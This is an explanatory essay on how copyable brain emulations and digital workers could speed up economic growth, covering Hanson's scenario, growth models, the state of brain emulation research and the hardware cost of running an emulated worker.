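# Economic growth with emulated human workers: how copyable minds would change the economy's doubling time

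## What a brain emulation is and how growth is measured

A whole-brain emulation, also called an "upload" or an "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so economists who write about emulated workers have to assume that an emulation could do the original person's job and would become cheap. Under those assumptions, firms could add workers about as quickly as factories make computers, and several economists and other researchers have argued that world economic output would double in years, months or even weeks. Output now doubles about every two decades.

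The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has worked on this scenario since the 1990s. According to his *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), building an emulation requires a scan of a brain at fine spatial and chemical resolution, a model of every type of brain cell, and a large, fast, parallel computer. Each cell model describes how incoming signals change the cell's internal state and what signals it sends out in response. The builders fit the scan of each cell to the model for its type, connect the models in the pattern of the original brain, and run the result. If the models are good enough, the emulation responds to a question or a request for work much as the person would have.

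In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that a good enough model of the brain's small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) should exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brains keep working despite small disturbances. A model that got each unit roughly right would then reproduce the person's general behaviour without every detail. This is a reasonable argument that such a model exists, but it has no bearing on how long people would need to find it, and Hanson conceded that the search might be hard. He also expected models that fell just short to fail badly. For instance, one with faulty hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad.

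Hanson compared the procedure to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer who knows a program's language can move it without understanding how the program works. The builders of an emulation would likewise need to understand cells, but not how the cells together produce thought. People designing human-level software from scratch have no such shortcut. An emulation would arrive with human skills, wants and limits, and for some time nobody could improve it much. In the 2012 talk, Hanson treats emulations as black boxes, so an employer cannot extract the part that makes music and use it alone, or merge two copies whose lives have diverged. His book on the scenario, *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), allows only a limited set of tweaks. The case for fast growth therefore requires only ordinary competence at a low price, not superhuman intelligence.

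Hanson also assumes that emulations come before designed software reaches human level. In his 2016 book, he judged from the rate of progress up to then that artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human level when the first emulations arrived. Progress since then makes that order look doubtful. We can still ask how emulations would affect growth if they came first, but the answer matters less in practice, since emulations would add little to an economy in which other software already did the same work more cheaply. Hanson leaves the question of whether an emulation would feel anything out of the economics, because output depends on the work it does.

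### The idea since 1994

The 1994 essay, published in the magazine *Extropy*, mainly argued that uploading would bring a sharp transition, starting the day investors found they could make money from it. The number of emulations could then grow as fast as factories built brains and bodies for them, wages would fall, and total wealth would rise. Hanson turned the argument into a formal growth model in 2001 and restated it in a magazine article in 2008.

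Early criticism focused on politics. The bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book, and he and Hanson debated it by email in 2006. In the published exchange, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007), Hughes recalled a talk at Oxford in which Hanson forecast an economy that doubled every couple of weeks. Hughes wanted governments to slow such a transition and redistribute its proceeds. He thought the scenario perceptive and did not dispute that the growth could happen, so the debate did little to test the economics. Hanson did clarify that his main argument had been that emulations would cost much less than people, and that he had not claimed they would be more capable.

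In *The Age of Em* (2016, enlarged paperback 2018), Hanson estimates that an economy of emulated workers would double every few weeks. He bases the figure on how long present-day factories take to duplicate their own mass and on the long-run historical trend in growth rates. He was still presenting the scenario in 2026, in a talk also titled *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026) at the Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend in Puerto Rico.

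### Copies, speed and hours

Emulated workers would differ from human ones in three ways that matter for growth. They would be easy to copy, they could run at different speeds, and their hardware could work day and night.

A technician would copy an emulation by reading out the state of its brain model and writing it into blank hardware while the original carried on. The copy would have the same memories and skills, and the two would diverge from that moment. Hanson used the example of a contract lawyer. A human one needs a childhood, an education and some years of practice, whereas a copy of an emulated one could take on a client straight away. A firm would pay for training once and spread the cost over as many copies as it could employ, as it does now with the cost of writing software. Hanson cautioned that employers would need time to absorb the copies, because jobs differ and people learn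 most of a job by working beside colleagues. He added that a large family of identical lawyers would think alike, which could be a handicap in work that depends on originality.

Of the three properties, speed probably contributes least to growth. The cost of running an emulation would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, an assumption that Hanson in 2012 extended to speeds ten million times human. An emulation at ten times human speed would then use hardware that could otherwise run ten copies at normal speed, and the firm would get ten days of labour per day either way. Hanson accordingly says in the 2016 book that running faster than humans should not much increase growth. Speed would instead help a firm coordinate. In a company of 341 people where every manager supervises four others, the top three layers contain 21 managers, who spend much of their time meeting with one another. One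 emulation at 21 times human speed could do all their jobs. Physical work and distance limit how fast an emulation can usefully run. A body that moves comfortably at sixteen times human speed has to be about one-sixteenth of human height, and emulations running a thousand times faster than people would notice a lag in virtual meetings if they were more than about 15 kilometres apart.

A forty-hour week fills less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, and a computer can run through all of them. But an emulation would get tired, because it behaves as the original brain would. Hanson's main solution is the "spur", a copy that a rested worker makes at the start of the working day and that ends, or retires, when the day's work is done. The hardware would then be free for the next fresh copy. He estimates that this would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the spur learned on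 the job would be lost.

In the 2012 talk Hanson had also suggested that emulations take their leisure at high speed, so that a worker could take a full break and be back in two minutes. To fit sixteen hours off into two minutes, the emulation must run at 480 times normal speed. If cost is proportional to speed, those two minutes cost as much as sixteen hours at normal speed. Fast leisure would keep colleagues from waiting but, unlike spurs, would not make labour cheaper.

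### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists usually measure an economy's size by its gross domestic product, the value of the goods and services it produces for final use in a year, and they correct growth figures for inflation. If output grows continuously at a rate *g*, it multiplies by e^(*gT*) over *T* years. Output doubles when that factor equals 2, so the doubling time is *T* = ln 2 / *g*, or about 0.69 divided by the growth rate. At 4.3 per cent a year, output doubles in about 16 years (0.69 / 0.043).

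The table uses continuous growth rates, while published figures compare one year's output with the previous year's. The difference hardly matters at ordinary rates, where a 3.1 per cent rise over a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 3.05 per cent. It becomes important at high rates, since a continuous rate of 45 per cent raises output by 57 per cent over a year.

| Continuous growth rate, per year | Doubling time | Output after one year, from 100 |
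|---|---|---|
| 3.05 per cent | about 23 years | 103 |
| 4.3 per cent | about 16 years | 104 |
| 45 per cent | about 18 months | 157 |
| 832 per cent | 1 month | 409,600 |
| 1,802 per cent | 2 weeks | about 6.7 billion |

An economy that doubles every month doubles twelve times in a year, which makes its output 4,096 times as large. If it doubles every two weeks, it doubles 26 times and its output becomes about 67 million times as large. No one expects such a pace to last long. Hanson, reasoning from past eras, guesses that the whole period of emulation-led growth would be over in a year or two.

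The top row of the table roughly matches current world growth. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5 per cent for 2025 and in October 2026 forecast 3.1 per cent for 2026 and 3.4 per cent for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). These rates imply doubling times of 20 to 23 years. In 2012 Hanson gave the current figure as 15 years, which would require growth of about 4.7 per cent. His baseline was somewhat fast, but this makes little difference to the argument, because a monthly doubling would be 180 times as fast as one every 15 years and about 270 times as fast as one every 23.

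The doubling time is the calendar time that total output takes to double. Total output can rise quickly while output per worker falls. Hanson expected something like this in 1994, when he warned that the number of emulations could grow much faster than their combined wealth. If output doubled every month, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would live through about 83 subjective years between doublings, so growth might seem slow to it.

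### Production functions

To work out how fast an economy could grow, economists start from a production function, a formula that gives total output for any quantities of inputs. The usual inputs are labour and capital, where capital means produced things that help to produce more, such as machines, buildings and computers. A common version is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology, meaning how much the economy gets out of given inputs. The exponents are round numbers for illustration. With *A* equal to 1, an economy of 100 machines and 100 workers produces 100 units of output.

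The exponent on an input is its output share, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one per cent. Adding one worker to the 100 raises output by about 0.6 per cent, to 100.6. Adding a machine instead would raise it by about 0.4 per cent. Because the two exponents sum to one, doubling both machines and workers exactly doubles output, to 200.

Doubling only one of them does much less. If the number of workers stays at 100 and machines are added a hundred at a time, output rises from 100 to 132, then 155, then 174, so the gains are 32, 23 and 19. Economists call this diminishing returns: each extra unit of an input adds less when the other inputs stay the same. Hanson made the same point in the 2012 talk when he remarked that a person with 1,000 machines is not that much more productive than a person with 500. With the exponents above, the person with 1,000 machines would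 be 32 per cent more productive.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, so the marginal product of labour in the starting economy is about 0.6 units. In a competitive market this is also the wage, because an employer who offered less would lose the worker to a rival, and one who offered more would lose money on the hire. A hundred workers at 0.6 each receive 60 of the 100 units, which is why the exponent is called a share. Marginal products change with the mix of inputs. With 200 machines instead of 100, one more worker adds about 0.8 units, so investment in machines raises wages. With 200 workers and the original 100 machines, one more worker adds about 0.45 units.

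The growth rate of output is approximately the growth rate of technology, plus 0.4 times the growth rate of capital, plus 0.6 times the growth rate of labour, where 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of output that go to capital and labour. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the stock of machines grows by 5 per cent and the workforce by 1 per cent, output grows by 1 + 2 + 0.6, or 3.6 per cent. A society that saves more can build machines faster and so raise the growth rate of capital. Labour has a larger weight than capital, but its growth has always depended on how many children people have and how long they take to grow up. If workers could be copied, investment could raise the growth rate of labour too.

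## Why copying makes labour as easy to expand as capital

A factory can build a thousand more lathes within a year or so, but a thousand more people who can run them take about twenty years to raise and train, and spending more does little to speed this up. Economists call an input accumulable if people can expand it by investing output in it. Machines, buildings and computers are accumulable, but skilled labour mostly is not. In *The Duplicator*, a 2021 essay about a machine that copies people instantly, Karnofsky points out that raising children takes parents' time and energy as well as money, and that people had fewer children as they became richer, so a larger output no longer brings a larger workforce.

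The shortage matters because labour is the largest input. Hanson wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. He concluded that a breakthrough in one small sector could not speed up the whole economy. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which produced less than 10 per cent of American output.

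Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a similar point in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They argue that labour is the one major input that reinvestment cannot increase, and that a technology able to change this would differ in kind from earlier inventions. This is their reply to the sensible objection that another invention should not be expected to speed up growth, since output per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 per cent a year even as electricity, cars and computers changed daily life.

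Emulations could change this. Since copies need no childhood or training, the workforce could grow as fast as factories made computers, and the number of computers can grow faster than the number of people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) notes that the stock of AI chips can double in a year, while the human population cannot, and reports that OpenAI raised its spending on computing from $6 billion to $13 billion in the year to mid-2025. But one buyer's growth is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could grow, because the rest of the economy did not have to double to supply that buyer.

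Someone would also have to pay for the copies, a condition Hanson set in 1994. He suggested that a copy could borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. The original might agree to these terms if wages were well above what a copy needed to live on.

### What held back earlier economies

Hanson describes economic history as a series of eras, each limited by an input that people could not easily expand. Foragers could easily have more children, but new sources of food became harder to find. Farmers could increase their numbers and most kinds of capital, but good land was limited, so extra workers and tools added less and less. Growth depended mostly on innovations that let farmers produce more from the land they had. Industrial economies have enough land and can build machines quickly, but they cannot quickly produce skilled workers. Their growth has therefore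 depended mostly on finding better ways to make and use machines.

By this account, labour could keep pace with capital in an emulation economy. Raw materials and space on Earth would eventually run short, but Hanson thinks emulations would have enormous room to grow first, partly because they would not depend on biological resources. He expects most early growth to come from making more workers and machines, and he thinks output might double in a month, a week or even less during this period.

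The history is only a sketch. Hanson also holds that better technology has produced most long-run growth, so a scarce input explains why people had to wait for innovations but not how quickly they came. His claim about emulations is easier to check because it can be expressed in numbers with a production function.

### A model with machines and emulations

With the earlier production function, *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, doubling capital alone raises output by 32 per cent, and multiplying capital by 32 only quadruples output. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output every time. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a magazine debate about AI and growth, gives the usual reason for expecting this: a society that doubled all its inputs could set up an identical copy of every existing production process.

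Capital alone cannot keep raising output because firms need workers to use it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that the scarcer input, labour, limits output, so it is most profitable to develop technology that raises what each worker can do. Rich countries have improved that kind of technology by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

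Suppose a rich economy cannot copy its workers, each of whom has $500,000 of capital and produces $180,000 a year. It saves 25 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out annually. In the first year, saving comes to $45,000 per worker and wear to $25,000, so capital grows by $20,000, or 4 per cent, and output by 1.6 per cent. Each later year adds less. Growth stops when capital reaches about $1.3 million per worker, because replacing worn-out machines then absorbs all the saving. Output per worker would be about $266,000 at that point, less than 50 per cent more than at the start.

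If savings can also buy emulations, at a cost of *c* dollars each, and each emulation does the work of one average person, investors will move money between machines and emulations until a dollar earns the same in either. With exponents of 0.4 and 0.6, this happens when machines make up 40 per cent of total wealth and emulations 60 per cent. If wealth then doubles, the economy has twice as many machines and twice as many workers, so output doubles. Diminishing returns disappear because output per dollar of wealth stays constant as wealth grows.

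Each year wealth rises by what people save and falls by what wears out. Dividing both by wealth gives

growth rate = saving rate × (output / wealth) − depreciation rate

Matching the formula to the starting economy gives a technology level of about 946 (180,000 divided by 500,000^0.4). Output per dollar of wealth is then roughly 482 / *c*^0.6.

If an emulation costs $100,000, for example, $1 million of wealth consists of $400,000 of machines and six emulations, which together produce about $482,000 a year. The owners save a quarter of this, about $121,000, and lose $50,000 to wear, so their wealth grows by about $71,000, or 7 per cent.

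| Cost of one emulation | Yearly output per dollar of wealth | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $0.12 | −2 per cent | none |
| $100,000 | $0.48 | 7 per cent | about 10 years |
| $10,000 | $1.92 | 43 per cent | about 19 months |

Emulations are equally easy to copy in all three rows, but the cost of each copy makes the difference between an economy that could not sustain itself and one that doubles in under two years. Each tenfold fall in cost multiplies output per dollar of wealth by about four. Copying lets investment expand the workforce, but fast growth also requires the copies to be cheap. Cost limits growth in Karnofsky's worked example too, where 100 people produce 100 units a year and can turn every 10 units into one more person. Even if they spend everything on copies, the population grows by only 10 per cent in the first year.

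The negative figure in the top row describes an economy whose only workers are emulations, which nobody would choose while people were available. Inventing a million-dollar emulation would therefore not shrink the economy. In the starting economy, a dollar of machinery adds about 14 cents a year to output and a dollar spent on million-dollar emulations adds about 11 cents, so firms would buy machines. With these figures, firms would start buying emulations at about $750,000 each. Trammell and Korinek model the same choice between equipment and robots and show that robots become worth building once capital per worker is high enough. They also show that firms would eventually build even expensive robots, because better technology raises wages.

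The model helps to reconcile two of Hanson's statements. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he attributed only a doubling or quadrupling of growth rates to the fast production of workers, and the rest of the increase to falling computing costs and faster innovation. Elsewhere he has suggested that the growth of inputs alone might make the economy double within a month. The first claim corresponds roughly to an emulation that costs $100,000. In the model, the second claim requires an emulation that costs about $85 at a saving rate of 25 per cent, or less than about $900 if the economy reinvested everything it produced.

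### Whether cheap workers can replace machines

At those very low costs, the model is well outside the range where anyone has tested it. If emulations cost $85 each, each would have only $57 of other capital, compared with $500,000 per worker in the starting economy. Even at $10,000, each would have under $7,000 of other capital and produce about $32,000 a year. That might be enough capital for an accountant who needs no office, but it would not be enough for a crew running a steelworks.

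The model allows this because its exponents build in an assumption about how readily firms can replace one input with another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means firms need machines and workers in fixed proportions, and a value of one gives the production function used here. Trammell and Korinek put today's value for capital and labour at no more than one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States.

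At a value of one half, with everything else unchanged, growth is about 4 per cent a year when an emulation costs $100,000 and 11 per cent when it costs $10,000. Further cost reductions raise growth very little. Growth could not exceed 17.5 per cent a year even if emulations were free, because the economy would still have to build machines for them out of its savings. If the economy saved all its output, it would double about every ten months.

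This partly supports a complaint by Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2016 that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks will keep the economy from ever doubling in a year, much less in a month, but he gave no numbers. One reader replied that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and real estate with a communications link, and that doubling these every month seemed perfectly reasonable. The reader counted what keeps an emulation running but left out the equipment it works with. In the starting economy, capital is worth nearly three years of output, so duplicating all of it would take nearly three years even if nobody consumed anything.

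The ceiling of 17.5 per cent is probably too low. Much of today's capital is houses, offices and roads that emulations would hardly use, and cheap emulated workers might find ways to build machines with less material or run them for more hours. But the economy could double within months only if machines could also multiply that fast, and being able to copy workers does not prove that they could.

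Depreciation also matters, since computers lose value faster than buildings. Under the earlier assumption that firms can substitute freely, growth at $10,000 per emulation would fall from 43 to 28 per cent if emulation hardware lost 30 per cent of its value each year while other capital lost 5 per cent. At $100,000, wealth would shrink by 8 per cent a year.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workers

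Erdil and Besiroglu made essentially the same calculation for AI systems able to replace human workers. They gave labour an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3, and set the technology level to match the United States in 2019, with 180 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output. They held technology constant and let investors divide their savings between machines and digital workers. The fastest growth comes from putting 70 per cent into workers. If depreciation is small enough to ignore, the result is

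growth rate ≈ 1,262 × saving rate / *c*^0.7

The paper defines growth as explosive when world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year. Under its formula, growth can reach that rate only if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual cost at about $15,000 per worker, based on the price of computation on a data-centre chip and an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 per cent is just enough for explosive growth. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and Japan, China and Singapore have saved considerably more. Without depreciation, the model with exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 also gives 30 per cent growth at this cost and saving rate, even though its starting figures are different.

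The result only just reaches the threshold, so small changes to the inputs can push it below. The second and last rows of the table follow Erdil and Besiroglu's discussion, and the other two apply their formula to costs they mention.

| Change to the calculation | Saving rate needed for 30 per cent growth |
|---|---|
| None | 20 per cent |
| Machines and digital workers both lose 30 per cent of their value a year | 40 per cent |
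| Each worker costs $37,500 | 38 per cent |
| Each worker also needs a $100,000 robot | 83 per cent |
| The brain does 10^16 operations per second | about 100 per cent |

The $37,500 figure is a correction to the $15,000 one. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a chip that costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy over three years and runs at 40 per cent of its capacity. On those assumptions, $15,000 pays for little more than one year of a brain's computation, but the formula requires the one-off cost of a worker who stays in the workforce. Paying up front for all three years would cost about $37,500. The robot in the fourth row is a spot-welding machine of the kind factories already use, and many workers would need no robot.

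Erdil and Besiroglu mention other gaps. A rush to buy chips would push up their price. New investment also takes time to become working equipment. They find that this delay reduces growth only slightly, but their equations suggest a larger effect. If investment takes a year to move halfway to its new level, growth of 30 per cent falls to about 23 per cent. Growth could also be faster, because the price of computing has halved about every two and a half years and firms could copy their best workers instead of average ones.

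The cost estimate is probably too low for emulations. It is for software that does as much computation as the brain, whereas an emulation has to model the brain's cells one by one, which may take far more. Erdil and Besiroglu also worry that if digital workers are mere equipment, all the extra output has to go to a fixed number of people, who may not easily consume a hundred times as much. This applies less to emulations, which would want things themselves, so their spending could grow with their numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse the calculation because it simplifies so much, but they think it shows that explosive growth is not unlikely even without technical progress.

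Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for digital workers keeps the exponent on machines at 0.3, so machines still face diminishing returns. The exponents on things money can buy sum to one only because money can now buy workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises such projections and traces them to the "AK" model, in which output is proportional to accumulated capital because the exponent on capital is set to one. That model describes the result well enough, but the calculation reaches it without setting the exponent on machines to one. A critic would have a stronger case by disputing that an emulation could replace a person in nearly every job, or by arguing that production also depends on something investors cannot expand.

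### From the first copies to a copied workforce

All these growth rates describe an economy in which copies already do most of the work. The number of emulations could at first grow much faster, because the money to buy them would come from a far larger human economy. An economy of 100 million human workers with the output assumed earlier produces $18 trillion a year. Spending 1 per cent of that on emulations at $10,000 each would add 18 million workers in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same effect for robots, with high returns attracting so much outside capital that, at least initially, only the speed of manufacture would limit their number.

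Total output would respond more slowly, because the first copies would be a small part of the workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run about 7 million digital workers in 2025, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. It based this on how much text AI systems process, how much they need to finish a task, and how fast people think. It judged 7 million too few for explosive growth even if each one could fully replace a person, since the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger. If that number doubled every year, it would take about nine years to match the roughly 3.6 billion human workers. After four years it would have added about 3 per cent to the workforce and, without extra machines, about 2 per cent to output.

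## What an emulated worker would cost and when copying would pay

The growth rates in the previous section depend heavily on the cost of one emulation, and the costs used there were either illustrations or estimates for ordinary software. Scanning a brain and building a working model of it would be a one-time cost, but every copy would need a computer for as long as it worked. Making more copies would spread the one-time cost over more workers without lowering the computing cost of each, so a firm deciding whether to make one more copy would look mainly at the price of the computer.

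### What researchers can model so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, describes three kinds of work that an emulation requires. Researchers need a map of how the neurons connect (a connectome), recordings of neural activity in a living animal, and a computer model fitted to both. To make the map, a laboratory preserves the brain after death, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photographs them and uses software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the tracing errors, which has been the most expensive step.

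| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system, about ten times over | simple movement in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain | neural activity during feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | over 70,000 | whole brain photographed, corrections under way in 2025 | some eye control, and swimming along with a moving scene |
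| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly uncorrected | patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly uncorrected | coarse activity patterns seen in brain scans |

None of these models is an emulation in the sense economists need. Zanichelli and colleagues scored the leading models on ten features, and none did well on all ten. The fruit fly model is among the best. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, fed a simulated taste of sugar into a model with the fly's full wiring, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But Schons, a physician who led the 2025 review, points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the group had silenced most of the model brain to keep it from interfering, and that the virtual fly could not fly, learn or sing.

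A wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain, because it shows which cells connect but not how each one responds. Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, and a computer from that decade could have run 300 simple model neurons, yet nobody has a convincing model of a whole worm. The best recordings of neural activity cover about half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third in a moving one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

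Researchers have already run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. The largest, published in 2024 by a group at Fudan University in China, had 86 billion simplified neurons and ran on about 14,000 graphics chips. The group had no human wiring map, so they estimated the connections from scans of one researcher's brain that were far too coarse to show individual cells. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

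For an employer, the most serious omission is probably learning. Even the more detailed of the two human-scale designs that Zanichelli and colleagues cost out leaves out the lasting changes in connections that store memories, so it could not form new memories. Hanson's contract lawyer has to remember on Thursday what a client said on Monday. The "spur" copies that last one working day would have less to remember, but they would still need to recall the morning's work in the afternoon.

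### The price and date of the first one

Schons expects a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, almost at the end of the century. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a timeline of a few decades, but one of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 review, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

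Tens of billions may be too low even on Schons's own figures. Extrapolating from the mouse, he estimates that a wiring map of the first human brain would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, and that each later map would cost tens of billions because the microscopes would already be paid for. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about $4 billion for the scan. That assumes combining a chemical method of swelling brain tissue with much faster microscopes, which nobody has yet done at the required resolution. The AI model Claude helped write the post and drafted most of the appendices, so its numbers deserve more checking than usual.

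Even a very expensive scan adds little to the cost of each worker if the scan is copied enough times. At 5 per cent interest, a $30 billion scan costs $1.5 billion a year to finance. That is $1.5 million a year per copy for 1,000 copies, more than any ordinary job would cover, but $25,000 for 60,000 copies and $1,500 for a million. A high scanning price would therefore limit the number of different people firms scanned more than the total number of workers. Hanson argued in 1994 that a few volunteers would be enough, because copies could borrow money to train for trades in which nobody had been scanned.

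This calculation assumes that the scan captures a trained person. Schons doubts that the first human emulations would do so, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough. He expects a generic human brain, without any particular individual's memories or personality. Such an emulation would lack, for example, a lawyer's knowledge of contract law, and a firm could not train it unless it could also learn. The emulated worker of the economic models therefore requires a faithful copy of one person and a working account of how brains change with experience, and Schons's dates do not cover either.

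*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* gives a reason to think the second will be hard. Laboratories can observe how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but the microscopes that show individual connections destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connections change over days. Drugs, stress and lack of sleep all alter how people learn, which suggests that small errors in the model could alter how an emulation learns. The emulation might then slowly become a different and less useful worker, and a firm would find this out only after running it for some time.

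### How much arithmetic a copy needs

Once a model exists, the cost of a copy depends on the computer needed to run it. In their early technical roadmap for brain emulation, published in 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating one human brain would take 10^15 to 10^30 arithmetic operations per second. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a model can leave out.

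Hanson assumed 10^15 in 1994. Joseph Carlsmith reached the same number as a central estimate in a 2020 report for the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, and Erdil and Besiroglu used it for their $15,000 digital worker. But Carlsmith was estimating how much computing would be enough to match the brain at its tasks with any program. An emulation has to do so by imitating the cells of one brain, which may take far more computing.

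The cost of the detailed route is easy to work out. In the more complex of their two designs, Zanichelli and colleagues divide each neuron into five parts and use a standard set of equations for its electrical behaviour. The computer updates everything every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. With about 170 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) and eight operations for each update, the synapses alone require

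170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second.

The neurons add only about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, bringing the total to about 1.4 × 10^19. That total is 14,000 times Hanson's assumption, and Schons gives a similar figure, about 10^19. The Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, performs about 67 trillion operations per second on this kind of work, so running one emulation at human speed would take about 209,000 of them.

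Nearly all of those updates are unnecessary. A typical neuron fires a few times a second or less, and between signals the state of a synapse fades in a way that a formula can predict. A program can therefore leave each synapse alone until a signal arrives, then calculate its current state in one step of about 100 operations. If each synapse receives one signal per second, the synapses together need only 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second. The neurons, which the computer still updates continuously, then require more computation than the synapses. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic with this method. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that it could cut the requirement by several orders of magnitude, but warn that the reduction is smaller in large networks where many neurons fire at once.

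Getting from there down to 10^15 operations per second would take a much simpler model. That total would allow about six operations per second for each synapse, with none left for the neurons. The simplest neuron equations in common use treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. They take 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, or 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 per second for a whole brain. A person's skills might survive that simplification, but nobody has tested this, even for a fly's full range of behaviour.

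### Why memory may matter more

The same trick does not reduce the memory needed, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse whether or not a signal is arriving. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up about 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The extra information needed for learning raises this to about 5 petabytes, and storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces it to about 3.5. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one emulation would need about 44,000 chips to hold it, nearly nine times as many as the arithmetic requires.

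The range usually quoted from the forum post is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 in the middle. The lower figures depend on dropping the weakest synapses, at least half of them in the central case and up to 90 per cent in the best case. No one has shown that a brain model would still behave properly without them. Still, 20,000 is a reasonable working number. Schons gives the same figure for a simpler model that needs 1 to 3 petabytes. The newest chip that Zanichelli and colleagues list has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 20,000 of them would hold 5.8 petabytes with every synapse included.

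The total could also be higher. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the top of that range would need about six times as much memory. Some models also divide a neuron into hundreds of parts instead of five.

Chips designed to imitate neurons run into the same limit. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five such systems could hold all the neurons in a human brain, but it would take more than 1,300 to hold the synapses.

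Memory also limits speed. All the chips have to exchange signals before each step, which simulates a tenth of a millisecond, so an emulation running at ten times human speed has only ten microseconds to complete each step. According to the forum post, present chips could reach about five times human speed. Hanson's emulations that run at a thousand or a million times human speed would need a different kind of machine.

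At modest speeds, though, a machine bought for its memory has spare arithmetic capacity, so the firm could run the worker up to about five times faster on almost the same hardware. This is an exception to Hanson's rule that cost rises in proportion to speed.

### When a copy pays for itself

Suppose a firm buys the hardware for one emulation at a price *P* and could sell it again at any time. For as long as it keeps the hardware, it gives up interest on its money, and it loses value as hardware gets cheaper. A copy is worth making if it adds to output at least as fast as those losses mount up:

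marginal product of the worker ≥ (interest rate + rate of price decline) × *P*

Hanson's 2001 growth model depends on this condition. The formula leaves out electricity, buildings and maintenance. It also leaves out the copy's living costs, which Hanson counted in 1994.

The left side can be estimated using the economy from the previous section, where a worker produces $180,000 a year and one more worker adds 60 per cent of that, or $108,000. An emulation's hardware could work longer hours than a person. If it does 96 hours of useful work a week instead of 40, which is within the factor of two or three that Hanson expects from spurs, it adds about $260,000 a year.

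The right side uses the chip price of $30,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu assume, so twenty thousand chips cost $600 million. This agrees well with the price of a whole supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as typical, and El Capitan, one of the most powerful, has 5.4 petabytes of memory. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year (0.69 / 2). With interest at 5 per cent, the firm loses money at a rate of 40 per cent of the hardware's price a year, which is $240 million, or about 900 times what the worker adds.

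Renting the chips would cost more. At the forum post's cloud price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. The rental price also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit.

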